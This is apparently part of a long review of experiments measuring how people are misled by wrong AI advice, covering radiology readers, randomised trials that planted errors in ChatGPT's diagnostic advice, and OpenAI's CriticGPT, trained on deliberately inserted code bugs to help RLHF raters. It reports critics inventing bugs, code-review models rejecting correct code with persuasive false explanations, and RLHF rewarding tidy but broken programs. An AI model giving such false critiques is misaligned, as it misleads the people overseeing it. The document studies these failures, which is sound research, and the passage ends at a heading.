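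Every Nottingham reader worked without AI in the first session and with it in the second. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used the same order and six-week interval. As in Bernstein's chest X-ray study, this fixed order can make changes over time look like effects of the AI.

One such change is regression to the mean, which could have raised specificity in the second session even if the tool had no effect. A specificity of 21% is strikingly low for such experienced readers, even on difficult cases. Extreme scores usually owe something to chance, and since the chance part doesn't repeat, the next score tends to be closer to the average. Regression probably doesn't account for the full 18-point rise, because the ten readers made 140 readings of these cases in each session, and chance variation in single readings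 largely cancels out over that many. It also does little to explain the fall in sensitivity, because 71% was not an extreme score.

A bigger worry is that the whole group's caution may have shifted. In screening, a reader who suspects cancer recalls the woman for more tests. When readers recall fewer women, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, as happened here.

| Cases | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI | Change |
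|---|---|---|---|
| 14 missed cancers | 10 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| 14 false alarms | 11 | 8.5 | −2.5 |

Suppose readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second session, and the advice also shifted recalls by an equal amount in whichever direction it pointed. The general drop would then be 3.5 cases in each group. The advice would change recalls by one case in each group, lowering them for the missed cancers (−3.5 − 1 = −4.5) and raising them for the false alarms (−3.5 + 1 = −2.5). In percentage points, the general drop would be 25 and the effect of the advice would be 7.

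These numbers are only an illustration, since there is no reason to think the advice's two effects were equal. But it is possible that the false alarms did mislead readers and that a general drop in recalls hid the effect. The AI could also have caused that drop, for example if readers felt safer dismissing their own suspicions with the software as a backup. Or readers may have been overcautious in their first session, in a test where cameras tracked their eyes, and relaxed by the second.

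Alberdi and colleagues' experiment makes it unlikely that order explains most of the fall in sensitivity. One group read with CAD, and a different group later read without it, yet the loss with CAD was similar. The two groups may have differed in skill, which weakens the comparison.

As Hall notes, the Nottingham experiment also used one company's software and readers with little experience of working with AI. It had ten readers and 14 cases of each error, so it is better evidence that the tool's misses are dangerous than of how large the danger is.

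### Balancing the order

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoided the problem of order. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. The researchers divided the scans at random into two sets. In the first session, readers had AI for one set and worked alone on the other. At least four weeks later they swapped, so practice and memory affected both conditions about equally.

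The false alarms were errors that the aneurysm detector mdbrain had made in routine use at a radiology practice in Munich. The team searched the practice's records for scans with true and false findings. Ten scans had at least one false positive, where the software had marked a harmless structure such as a loop in a vessel. The other ten had only correct findings. Two senior neuroradiologists confirmed the right answers by reading the scans, although only one patient had also had catheter angiography, the most reliable test.

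A false alarm presumably shows up in written records because a radiologist recognised it and wrote that down, so a sample found by searching those records may leave out the most convincing ones. The researchers also prepared readers to trust the tool by showing them five examples of correct findings, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

Readers rated each artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present). The table covers the ten false alarms. Each group of three readers made 30 judgments of these with AI and 30 without.

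| Readers | Rated 1 without AI | Rated 1 with AI | MRI follow-ups without AI | MRI follow-ups with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 (63.3%) | 7 (23.3%) | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 (60.0%) | 14 (46.7%) | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 (63.3%) | 19 (63.3%) | 8 | 6 |

The unaided columns show that the three groups were almost equally likely to dismiss these structures without AI, so the later difference between them can't come from the inexperienced readers having started lower. The Dratsch mammography experiment left that possibility open. On these cases, experience protected readers from false alarms. However, each group had only three members, so one unusual person could change its result considerably.

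The 40-point drop among inexperienced readers is a change in confidence, and not all of it is lost accuracy. Kim and colleagues counted a rating of 1 or 2 as "no aneurysm", so a reader who moved from "certainly not" to "likely not" still gave the right verdict. Across verdicts on all 20 scans, the inexperienced readers' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.20), while their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% (p = 0.001). The aid therefore helped the same readers it misled, at least on scans where it had marked every aneurysm.

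The harm is clearer in what readers wanted to do next. Inexperienced readers recommended more than twice as many follow-up MRIs for the false findings when they had AI. In the resident simulation with invented cancer risks, wrong advice similarly changed how some residents managed a case they had categorised correctly. Legal worries may add to the effect. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it.

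False alarms would be less frequent in practice, but still common. Kim and colleagues calculate that about 16% of all examinations would produce a false alarm, assuming that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and that the software catches 91.2% of aneurysms and clears 83.5% of patients without one. On these assumptions, only about one alarm in ten would be real. Kim and colleagues report one in nine, apparently because they divide true alarms by false alarms instead of by all alarms.

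Kim and colleagues didn't test cases where the software missed an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed the company had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might overlook. The Nottingham readers did worst when their AI missed something.

### A model that failed on the easier cases

A study doesn't need to over-represent a model's errors if the model errs often enough. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, trained a model to detect abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. It did well on laboratory test images but poorly on X-rays from an Australian hospital. The team chose 21 of the hospital's examinations at random, and the model was right on only 12.

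Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones were each assigned three examinations. They first judged each image without help, then saw the model's heatmap. After the last image in an examination, they saw the model's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

| Stage | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| After the heatmap | 49.2% | 58.8% |
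| After the diagnosis | 62.6% | 57.5% |

The unaided answers show that participants responded to the advice more than the final accuracy gap of 5.1 points suggests. Vulnerability was 4.8 points and benefit 13.4, but the difficulty difference was −13.1, because participants found the examinations that the model got wrong easier than the others (4.8 + 13.4 − 13.1 = 5.1). Natural errors therefore don't always occur on cases that people find hard. A model can fail because a hospital's images differ from those in its training data, which may not make them harder for a person to read.

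The split isn't exact, because participants gave their unaided answers image by image and their final answers after seeing the whole examination. Seeing more images would probably have improved accuracy even without AI, so the true benefit was probably smaller than 13.4 points and the true vulnerability larger than 4.8. The team reports a statistically significant change where the AI was right (p = 0.002) but not where it was wrong.

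Students lost 9.6 points when the model was wrong, compared with 4.3 for qualified radiographers. Students were also more likely to say the model's diagnosis had changed their minds (32.7% compared with 19.3%). The difference is in the same direction as in the aneurysm experiment, but the conditions were much worse. Participants used whatever device they had, and 40 of the 94 read the X-rays on a phone.

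### Why false alarms misled some readers and not others

False alarms clearly harmed accuracy in the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein's team and made inexperienced readers more suspicious in the aneurysm experiment. In the Nottingham study, however, readers did better on the false-alarm cases with AI than without it.

| Readers | False alarm shown as | Order | Cleared without AI | Cleared with AI |
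|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | The word "Abnormal" | Unaided first | 48.6% | 14.0% to 19.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced | A marked area | Balanced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, very experienced | A marked area | Balanced | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Taib and colleagues | A marked area with a score | Unaided first | 21% | 39% |

For the aneurysm readers, "cleared" means the most confident rating, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

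One possible explanation is that the Nottingham tool showed a suspicion score for each region it marked. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the tool placed three prompts, two scored 35 out of 100 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious without AI, and only two did with it. A reader who was already worried about a region may have found a score of 35 reassuring. Readers can't get that reassurance from the word "Abnormal" on a chest X-ray, and Kim and colleagues don't describe any score beside the aneurysm marks.

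If this is right, part of the disagreement is about what counts as wrong advice. The team classed this mammogram as a false positive because the display threshold was 10. With a threshold of 40, the same output would have counted as correctly finding nothing. If the explanation is right, false alarms with high scores should still mislead people. The team could check this by comparing readers' results across the scores of the 14 cases, though with so few cases only a large difference would show. A new experiment could hide the scores from half the readers.

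Scores can't be the whole explanation, because the very experienced aneurysm readers resisted the AI's errors without them. The Nottingham readers were also experienced, so they may have been harder to mislead. But experience would explain only why their specificity didn't fall, not why it rose, since they were just as experienced in the unaided session, when they cleared only three of the 14 cases.

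Those 14 cases were also unusually hard for people. Readers working alone cleared only 21% of them, so they had less accuracy to lose than Bernstein's readers did. That low starting point makes any harm hard to detect, whatever the readers thought of the advice. It can't by itself produce an improvement, which would require some other change, such as in the readers' general willingness to recall or in how much chance affected their scores.

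The last possible explanation is the order of the sessions. Bernstein's readers also worked unaided first, and their false alarms rose, so having AI in the second session doesn't always make people more lenient. The aneurysm experiment balanced the order, so practice can't explain the harm there, where inexperienced readers became more suspicious. In Nottingham, though, the order may have concealed some harm.

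The low scores seem the most convincing explanation for the improvement, and the hard cases seem a good explanation for why so little harm was visible. A general drop in recalls can't be ruled out until someone repeats the Nottingham experiment with half the readers starting with AI.

According to AuntMinnie, the Nottingham team suggests that vendors should concentrate on reducing false negatives, since "human readers may dismiss false-positive suggestions", but without increasing the number of prompts. A better model could do both, but lowering the threshold of an existing one adds prompts. In the pooled figures from the review of screening errors, moving from the highest threshold to the lowest would prevent about 10 misses per 10,000 examinations and add about 6,100 false alarms. The Nottingham team also found that reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four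 or more. If the extra alarms had low scores and went to experienced readers, their main effect might be longer reading times. With readers like the inexperienced group in Munich, many of the extra alarms could lead to unnecessary follow-up tests.

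## Randomised trials with errors written into chatbot advice

For a written case, a chatbot can give a doctor a diagnosis, the findings for and against it, and the tests to order next, all in confident prose. This is more to read than a category or a mark on a scan, and the doctor can leave it unopened. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues studied the effect of errors in such advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that ran from June to August 2025. They randomly split the doctors into two groups and planted errors in the advice for only one of them, whereas most of the radiology experiments gave every reader some wrong advice.

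### Three altered cases out of six

Forty-four physicians in Pakistan took part. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. One group of 22 received ChatGPT's recommendations unmodified. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

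The team planned to use "subtle yet clinically significant errors" that trained doctors should be able to identify, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration. According to an earlier pre-registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the language model would generate the flawed information itself. Wrong advice written this way can read as fluently as correct advice, so doctors have to judge it on its medical content. The team also put the cases in random order so that doctors could not learn where to expect errors.

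Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The main score covered the doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the proposed next steps. A secondary score covered only the diagnosis the doctor thought most likely.

| Measure | No planted errors | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
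| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The intervals come from the preprint. The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the raw ones, but both show a substantial loss. If every doctor finished all six cases, each group gave 132 top-choice diagnoses, and the raw difference is about 19 fewer correct diagnoses in the group with planted errors. Scores for diagnostic reasoning also varied more in that group (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), as one would expect if wrong advice ruined some answers and left others untouched.

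### What the 14 points contain

Both groups judged the same altered cases, one with wrong advice and the other with right advice, so the cases were equally difficult for both. Random assignment also makes the groups equally skilled on average. The difference in their performance is therefore vulnerability (the harm from wrong advice) plus benefit (the gain from right advice).

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, they must have lowered scores on the altered cases by about 28 points. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A doctor who catches ChatGPT in a mistake on the second case may distrust its correct advice on the third. If this lowered scores on the unaltered cases by 4 points, the loss on the altered ones would be 24. Catching a mistake may instead make doctors more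 careful on every case, which would raise scores on the unaltered cases and mean the loss on the altered ones was above 28. Comparing the two groups on the unaltered cases alone would show whether either happened.

The 28-point difference is also an average that includes doctors who never saw the errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The other 30% couldn't be misled by advice they didn't open, so they contribute roughly nothing to the difference. Dividing by 0.7 gives an effect of about 40 points on the altered cases for doctors who consulted ChatGPT. If some of them opened the advice on only a few cases, the effect of reading a wrong recommendation would be even larger.

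The diluted figure is relevant to a hospital that plans to offer an optional chatbot, because some of its doctors will ignore the chatbot too. The larger figure better indicates how persuasive the wrong advice was and what might happen if the software displayed its advice automatically.

No group worked without AI, so neither figure separates vulnerability to wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives some idea of how large the benefit might be. In it, 58 physicians in Pakistan, also trained to use language models, diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4o. Those with access scored 71.4% and those using only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

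If right advice brought the same benefit on the altered cases in the later trial, that benefit would account for nearly all of the 28 points. Vulnerability would be close to zero, and doctors with wrong advice would have done about as well as doctors with no AI. But the comparison is loose. Scores with unaltered AI help were 13.5 points higher in the later trial, so the cases, the grading or the form of the help probably differed. The benefit also varies widely between experiments. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine, using a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning. If the benefit in the later trial were also near zero, almost all of the 28 points would be due to vulnerability.

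Qazi's team concludes that wrong recommendations "significantly degrade" diagnostic performance. The trial supports this when wrong recommendations are compared with correct ones, but it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without the chatbot. They may well have, since wrong advice has pushed doctors below their unaided accuracy in other studies. This happened with Bernstein's chest X-ray readers and in a diagnostic simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes in a discussion of AI and medical education.

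### Would a human colleague have misled them too?

Another objection, from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, is that the trial doesn't show a bias specific to machines, because wrong information from a human colleague misleads doctors too. Many junior doctors would write down a wrong diagnosis if a cardiologist confidently gave it to them over the phone. If just as many would do so after reading it in a ChatGPT recommendation, the trial measured how much doctors rely on advice in general, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for that.

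The objection is correct, and adding an unaided group would not answer it, because the harm may not depend on the advice coming from a machine.

Doctors may have been sensible to trust ChatGPT. In the team's earlier trial, the language model working alone outscored physicians using it by 11.5 points. A doctor who knows this and can't decide between two diagnoses has a good reason to pick the model's. That will sometimes lead to a wrong diagnosis, but following advice that is usually better than one's own judgement isn't necessarily a bias.

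To test whether errors do more harm when the advice is attributed to a machine, researchers would need to give other doctors the same recommendations, word for word, under a human colleague's name. Two groups would see advice attributed to ChatGPT, one with planted errors and one without, and two more would see the same texts attributed to a colleague. The effect specific to the machine is the loss caused by errors in the ChatGPT groups minus the loss in the colleague groups. If wrong advice lowered scores by 28 points under ChatGPT's name and 25 under the colleague's, only 3 points would be specific to the machine.

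Such a trial would need about four times as many participants as Qazi's, or roughly 176 doctors, to estimate a difference between two differences as precisely as Qazi's team estimated one. The researchers would also have to choose the colleague carefully, because doctors may defer more to a senior specialist than to ChatGPT, and less to a classmate. The text must also be believable under both names. Many doctors now recognise a chatbot's style and would find it odd in a colleague's advice.

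That fluent, assured style could itself make people accept a generative model's output more readily than they should, a concern Sánchez calls plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would have to vary the wording, for example by comparing a polished recommendation with a colleague's hurried note containing the same wrong diagnosis. Putting a human name on the same text would not test it, because the text would be equally fluent in every group.

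Whether a human adviser would have caused the same mistakes matters little when estimating harm to patients, since the patient still has the wrong diagnosis. It also matters little when testing whether doctors can catch a chatbot's errors. Doctors who miss those errors are overseeing the chatbot poorly, even if they would do no better with a colleague's advice.

The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors trust wrong advice because a machine produced it, training them about AI might help, although the doctors in this trial had already had 20 hours of it. If they trust any confident second opinion, it might work better to have them write down their own diagnosis before asking anyone. The distinction also matters to a hospital choosing between a chatbot and a human second opinion. If wrong advice from either is equally persuasive, the hospital should prefer whichever is wrong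 less often, and the vulnerability measured with ChatGPT is not a reason to reject the chatbot.

*Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises an article in which Rodman and Zwaan propose judging a language model partly by whether a doctor and the model together perform better than human reasoning alone. Testing this requires an unaided group, which the trial lacked, and a realistic share of wrong advice. A trial in which half the recommendations are wrong can't show whether the pair does better in practice.

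### A traffic light next to the advice

In June 2026 the Lahore team posted a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which tested a way to protect doctors from wrong recommendations. The team gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups had deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations, and one group also saw two cues designed to help them decide how far to trust the advice.

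One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, displayed above the recommendation. The other was a confidence score for the particular recommendation, averaged across three language models from different families and shown with a coloured light. According to Syfrah (2026), a copy of the trial's registration, red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange meant that it was at least that high but below 100%. Green meant 100%, and still came with a warning to be careful.

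The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though the true gain could be anywhere from trivial to large. The team registered a target of 50 participants and ended with 72. The extra recruitment is harmless if they decided on it before seeing any results, but otherwise the p-value overstates the evidence.

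The second trial had no group with error-free advice, so it doesn't show how much of the loss from wrong advice the cues recovered. The gain with cues was about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the second trial used a newer model and different doctors.

#### Which cases improved?

The 7.6 points are an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice. A gain means less vulnerability to the wrong advice or more benefit from the right advice, depending on the case. Since the two kinds of case count equally, their gains must add up to 15.2 points, but very different combinations would give that total.

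| Change on altered cases | Change on unaltered cases | What the cues did |
|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | Protected doctors from wrong advice at no cost |
| +7.6 | +7.6 | Helped doctors reject wrong advice and accept right advice |
| +25.2 | −10.0 | Protected doctors from wrong advice but made them reject some right advice |

The gain probably didn't come from the unaltered cases alone. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% in the first trial, and another 15.2 points would take them to a perfect score. If scores in the second trial were similar, at least part of the improvement came from the altered cases. Although the registration had ruled out data sharing, Qazi and colleagues now promise to release the participants' data once a journal publishes the article. Anyone could then calculate how much of the gain came from each type of case.

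The split would also help explain how the cues worked. ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same number on every case, so it can make a doctor more or less willing to accept advice but can't show which recommendations are bad. The light changes from case to case, so it can help doctors tell right advice from wrong. The trial can't separate the cues' effects because the same group saw both. Separating them would require four groups that see neither cue, only the accuracy figure, only the light, or both.

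The general accuracy figure was also misleading in this trial, because half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Unless ChatGPT scores about 50% on standard medical tests, the figure overstated how far doctors could trust the advice they saw. Any protection against the errors more likely came from the light than from the figure.

The meaning of the 7.6-percentage-point gain depends on how cases were graded. Under the registered scheme, the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points, each of the three listed diagnoses earned 1, and each next step earned at most 1. If each listed diagnosis could also earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, a case would be worth 30 points, and the top diagnosis would make up 60% of the score. The gain could then come from about three more correct top diagnoses for every four doctors, who would judge 24 cases between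 them.

### Would the light catch ChatGPT's own mistakes?

Planted errors are a favourable test for this kind of light. The researchers took cases for which they could supply a correct recommendation and replaced it with a wrong one. If the three rating models can also solve those cases, they will disagree with the planted error and the light will turn red. When ChatGPT makes an error on its own, other models trained on much of the same medical text may also get the case wrong.

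Suppose each of the three models would detect a natural error half the time. All three would miss it in one case in eight if they fail independently, but in half of all cases if they always fail on the same ones. When all three assign full confidence to the wrong answer, the doctor sees a green light next to a mistake, which may be worse than seeing no light.

Researchers can check for this without recruiting any doctors. They could collect cases that ChatGPT got wrong without anyone inserting an error, have the three models rate its answers, and count how many get a red light. They should do the same with its correct answers, because doctors would soon learn to ignore a light that is red for most of those too.

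A study of dermatology questions suggests how much a reassuring cue could matter when errors occur naturally. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to the sources it found. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. The team planted no errors, but CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases in which a physician judged its answer.

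The published counts are detailed enough to work out all the parts of the accuracy gap.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Right before seeing it | Right after seeing it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) | −18.5 points |
| Right | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) | +16.1 points |

The 55.9-point gap consists of 18.5 points from vulnerability, 16.1 from benefit and 21.3 from the difference in question difficulty. The difficulty part is the largest because CORA's errors were on questions that physicians also found hard.

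Physicians were more likely to follow CORA's answer when they thought its sources supported it. When CORA was wrong and they saw no support for its answer in the sources, they kept their own correct answer 23 times out of 25. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own only 8 times out of 23. Apparent support was useful when CORA was right. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's correct one in 76.9% of cases with apparent support, compared with 34.0% without it.

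These differences may exaggerate the influence of the sources. Physicians judged the support themselves, and those already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the support separately from the answer, but they may not have done so. The Lahore team avoided this problem by randomly assigning doctors to see the light or not, but it tested only planted errors. A better test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could randomly show or hide the light on ChatGPT's own mistakes and report results separately for the mistakes that got a green light.

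## Bugs inserted into code to train and test AI critics

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method fails where raters miss faults. If raters don't notice that a tidy program crashes on empty files, and prefer it to a clumsy one that works, training makes tidy, broken programs more common.

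One remedy is to give raters a critic, a language model trained to point out faults in another model's answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. They needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert some.

The paper gives an example of CriticGPT critiquing a natural error. ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens files only inside a folder named "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder named "/safedir2". CriticGPT quoted the faulty line, explained that similarly named folders would pass, and suggested a safer check.

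### How contractors planted the bugs

The contractors came from the pool of people who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. Each took an answer that ChatGPT had written, mostly Python code, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. They then ran a critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once.

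This check mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always finds. If the critic finds a bug with probability p on each try, the bug passes the check with probability 1 − p³, the chance that the critic misses it at least once in three tries. A bug the critic finds 99% of the time passes only 3% of the time, one it finds 90% of the time passes 27% of the time, and one it finds half the time passes 88% of the time. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it still made the bugs noticeably subtler, for the research team as well as for the critics. Contractors who can see which bugs the critic catches can presumably learn to write different ones. The team also replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project, so later contractors had to get their bugs past a different model.

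The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on criteria such as whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it included a made-up problem, and how good it was overall. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

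The critic therefore also went through RLHF and depended on human raters in the same way. But these raters knew of at least one serious bug in the code because they had inserted it.

### Why a known bug helps

Suppose one critique says that a function skips the last line of a file, and another says that its variable names are confusing. A rater who already knows about the skipped line can see at once that the first critique is better. Otherwise, the rater must work out whether the claim is true, and may instead choose the critique that is better written.

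Known bugs also made raters more consistent. They agreed more often on whether a critique had caught the planted bug than on more subjective questions, such as whether it was comprehensive. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better, but agreed more when the code came with a planted bug and a description of it. Disagreement matters because the reward model learns from these rankings, and it learns little from a pair of critiques that two raters rank in opposite orders.

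McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of unaltered code. These did much worse than critics trained on inserted bugs, both on inserted bugs and on bugs that raters had caught in ordinary work. The result on caught bugs is more informative, because critics trained on inserted bugs might do better at finding inserted bugs just from practice.

The evidence for this comparison is weaker than for the main results because GPT-4, not people, did the grading. The comparison also doesn't show why the inserted bugs helped. The team suspects that disagreement between raters produced a worse reward model. But critics trained on unaltered answers may also have had fewer useful examples to learn from, since many of those answers contain no serious fault. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a critic on natural bugs that come with descriptions, which would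 serve as reference answers without any tampering.

### Inserted bugs and bugs that somebody had caught

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on code with inserted bugs that they had kept out of training. They also used code from ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down during ordinary work, citing a clear fault.

| | Inserted bugs | Caught bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the mistake | A contractor, on purpose | ChatGPT, by itself |
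| How it got into the set | A critic usually had to miss it at least once in three tries | A rater had noticed it |
| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Preference for model critiques over human ones | More than 80% | 63% |

Neither the inserted bugs nor the caught bugs are a representative sample of ChatGPT's mistakes. Contractors may insert bugs in places where ChatGPT rarely goes wrong. The caught bugs are real ChatGPT errors, but they exclude every error that raters missed, which are the errors that damage RLHF.

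The way bugs were selected is unlikely to explain why raters preferred the critics' work to the contractors' in both sets. The one-in-three check removed some bugs that critics find easily, which should have lowered the critics' scores on inserted bugs. The caught bugs favoured people, since a person had already found each one.

The contractors who wrote the human critiques were experienced but not exceptional. They reported a median of five years with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task, and could run the code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The team attributes this mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard.

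The 63% on caught bugs is the share of comparisons in which raters gave CriticGPT's critique a higher overall rating than a human's, counting ties as half, not the share of bugs found. The paper reports 62.8%, with a 69% confidence interval from 60.5% to 65.1%. The more common 95% interval would be wider, from about 58% to 67%. The preference for CriticGPT is still clear, but it is much smaller than on inserted bugs.

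Part of the drop probably comes from people doing better on easier bugs, and training may also account for some of it. The version of CriticGPT without a final search step had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Training a critic on inserted bugs can therefore make it better at finding the kinds contractors tend to insert, but less likely to report the errors ChatGPT actually makes.

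To look for errors that nobody had caught, the team ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these tasks weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

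The extra 18 points suggest that the critic found many real faults, but other effects may have contributed. The answers it flagged may have been worse than the average "flawless" answer, in which case reviewers would have marked more of them down even without help. A critique could also persuade a reviewer that a good answer was bad. Without ground truth for these answers, we can't tell how often that happened.

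### Invented bugs

Critics also report bugs that don't exist. In the "/safedir" example, CriticGPT added complaints about other lines, including one that the function opened files only for reading. McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT overstated how serious these other problems were. In another example, at least one of its comments on a short encryption program was false.

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT, but much more often than people did. A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To adjust this balance, the team generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques. The team didn't know which setting would be best for RLHF,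 because testing this would have required collecting separate ratings at each setting and training a model on each set.

Newer models still reject correct code, though the best ones do so much less often. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to review short pieces of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Each design came in a correct version and a buggy one, and the reviewer saw only one of them. Together, the models rejected correct code 325 times and accepted buggy code 59 times. GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct versions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often reject correct code, sometimes with persuasive explanations that don't justify the verdict.

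Mahmud also checked whether reviewers rejected buggy code for the right reasons. On average, about 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. It called 74% of the buggy versions buggy and correctly explained only 41%. Reviewers can also name a defect and still accept the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a Claude Haiku model on a high-effort setting accepted 28 wrong code changes and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. These 16 bugs count as caught only if one scores the comments rather than the verdicts.

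The order in which a model writes its answer also affects its accuracy. Mahmud's reviewers normally gave a verdict first and a reason second. Three of the weaker reviewers became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they had to trace the code step by step before the verdict, mostly because they rejected correct code less often. Telling them to trace the code after the verdict didn't help.

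### People and critics together

McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft of their own critiques. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

On the caught bugs, critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and more comprehensive than critiques people wrote alone. Raters preferred the joint critiques to the human ones 60.4% of the time. The joint critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's but more than the human ones, so the contractors removed some of the bad comments and let others through.

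This is the closest the paper comes to measuring how people respond to a wrong critic. It suggests that they accept some false comments but doesn't show how many. Finding out would require marking every false comment in the drafts and counting how many survived. The figures also combine invented bugs with trivial complaints, and a contractor who keeps a correct but unimportant comment hasn't been misled.

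In these tests the team measured the quality of critiques, assuming that catching more problems leads to better ratings. They tested this assumption directly in one experiment with competition programming problems. Contractors saw two programs for the same problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Some also saw a critique of each program.

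The critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that these bugs were too hard for the critic. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to find convincing failures, while the critic had one attempt at each program. They also used an early critic without the search procedure, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger critic could do.

An average effect of zero can also result from a benefit and a harm that cancel out. Suppose people pick the right program 70% of the time without help. The critiques favour the right program in 60% of pairs and raise accuracy there to 80%. In the other 40%, they favour the wrong program and lower accuracy to 55%. Overall accuracy is still 70% (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 55), although the benefit is 10 points and the vulnerability is 15. The average would be the same if the critiques had contained no useful information and people had ignored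 them. Researchers could distinguish these cases by splitting the pairs according to whether the critiques favoured the right program.

### The experiment with false critiques

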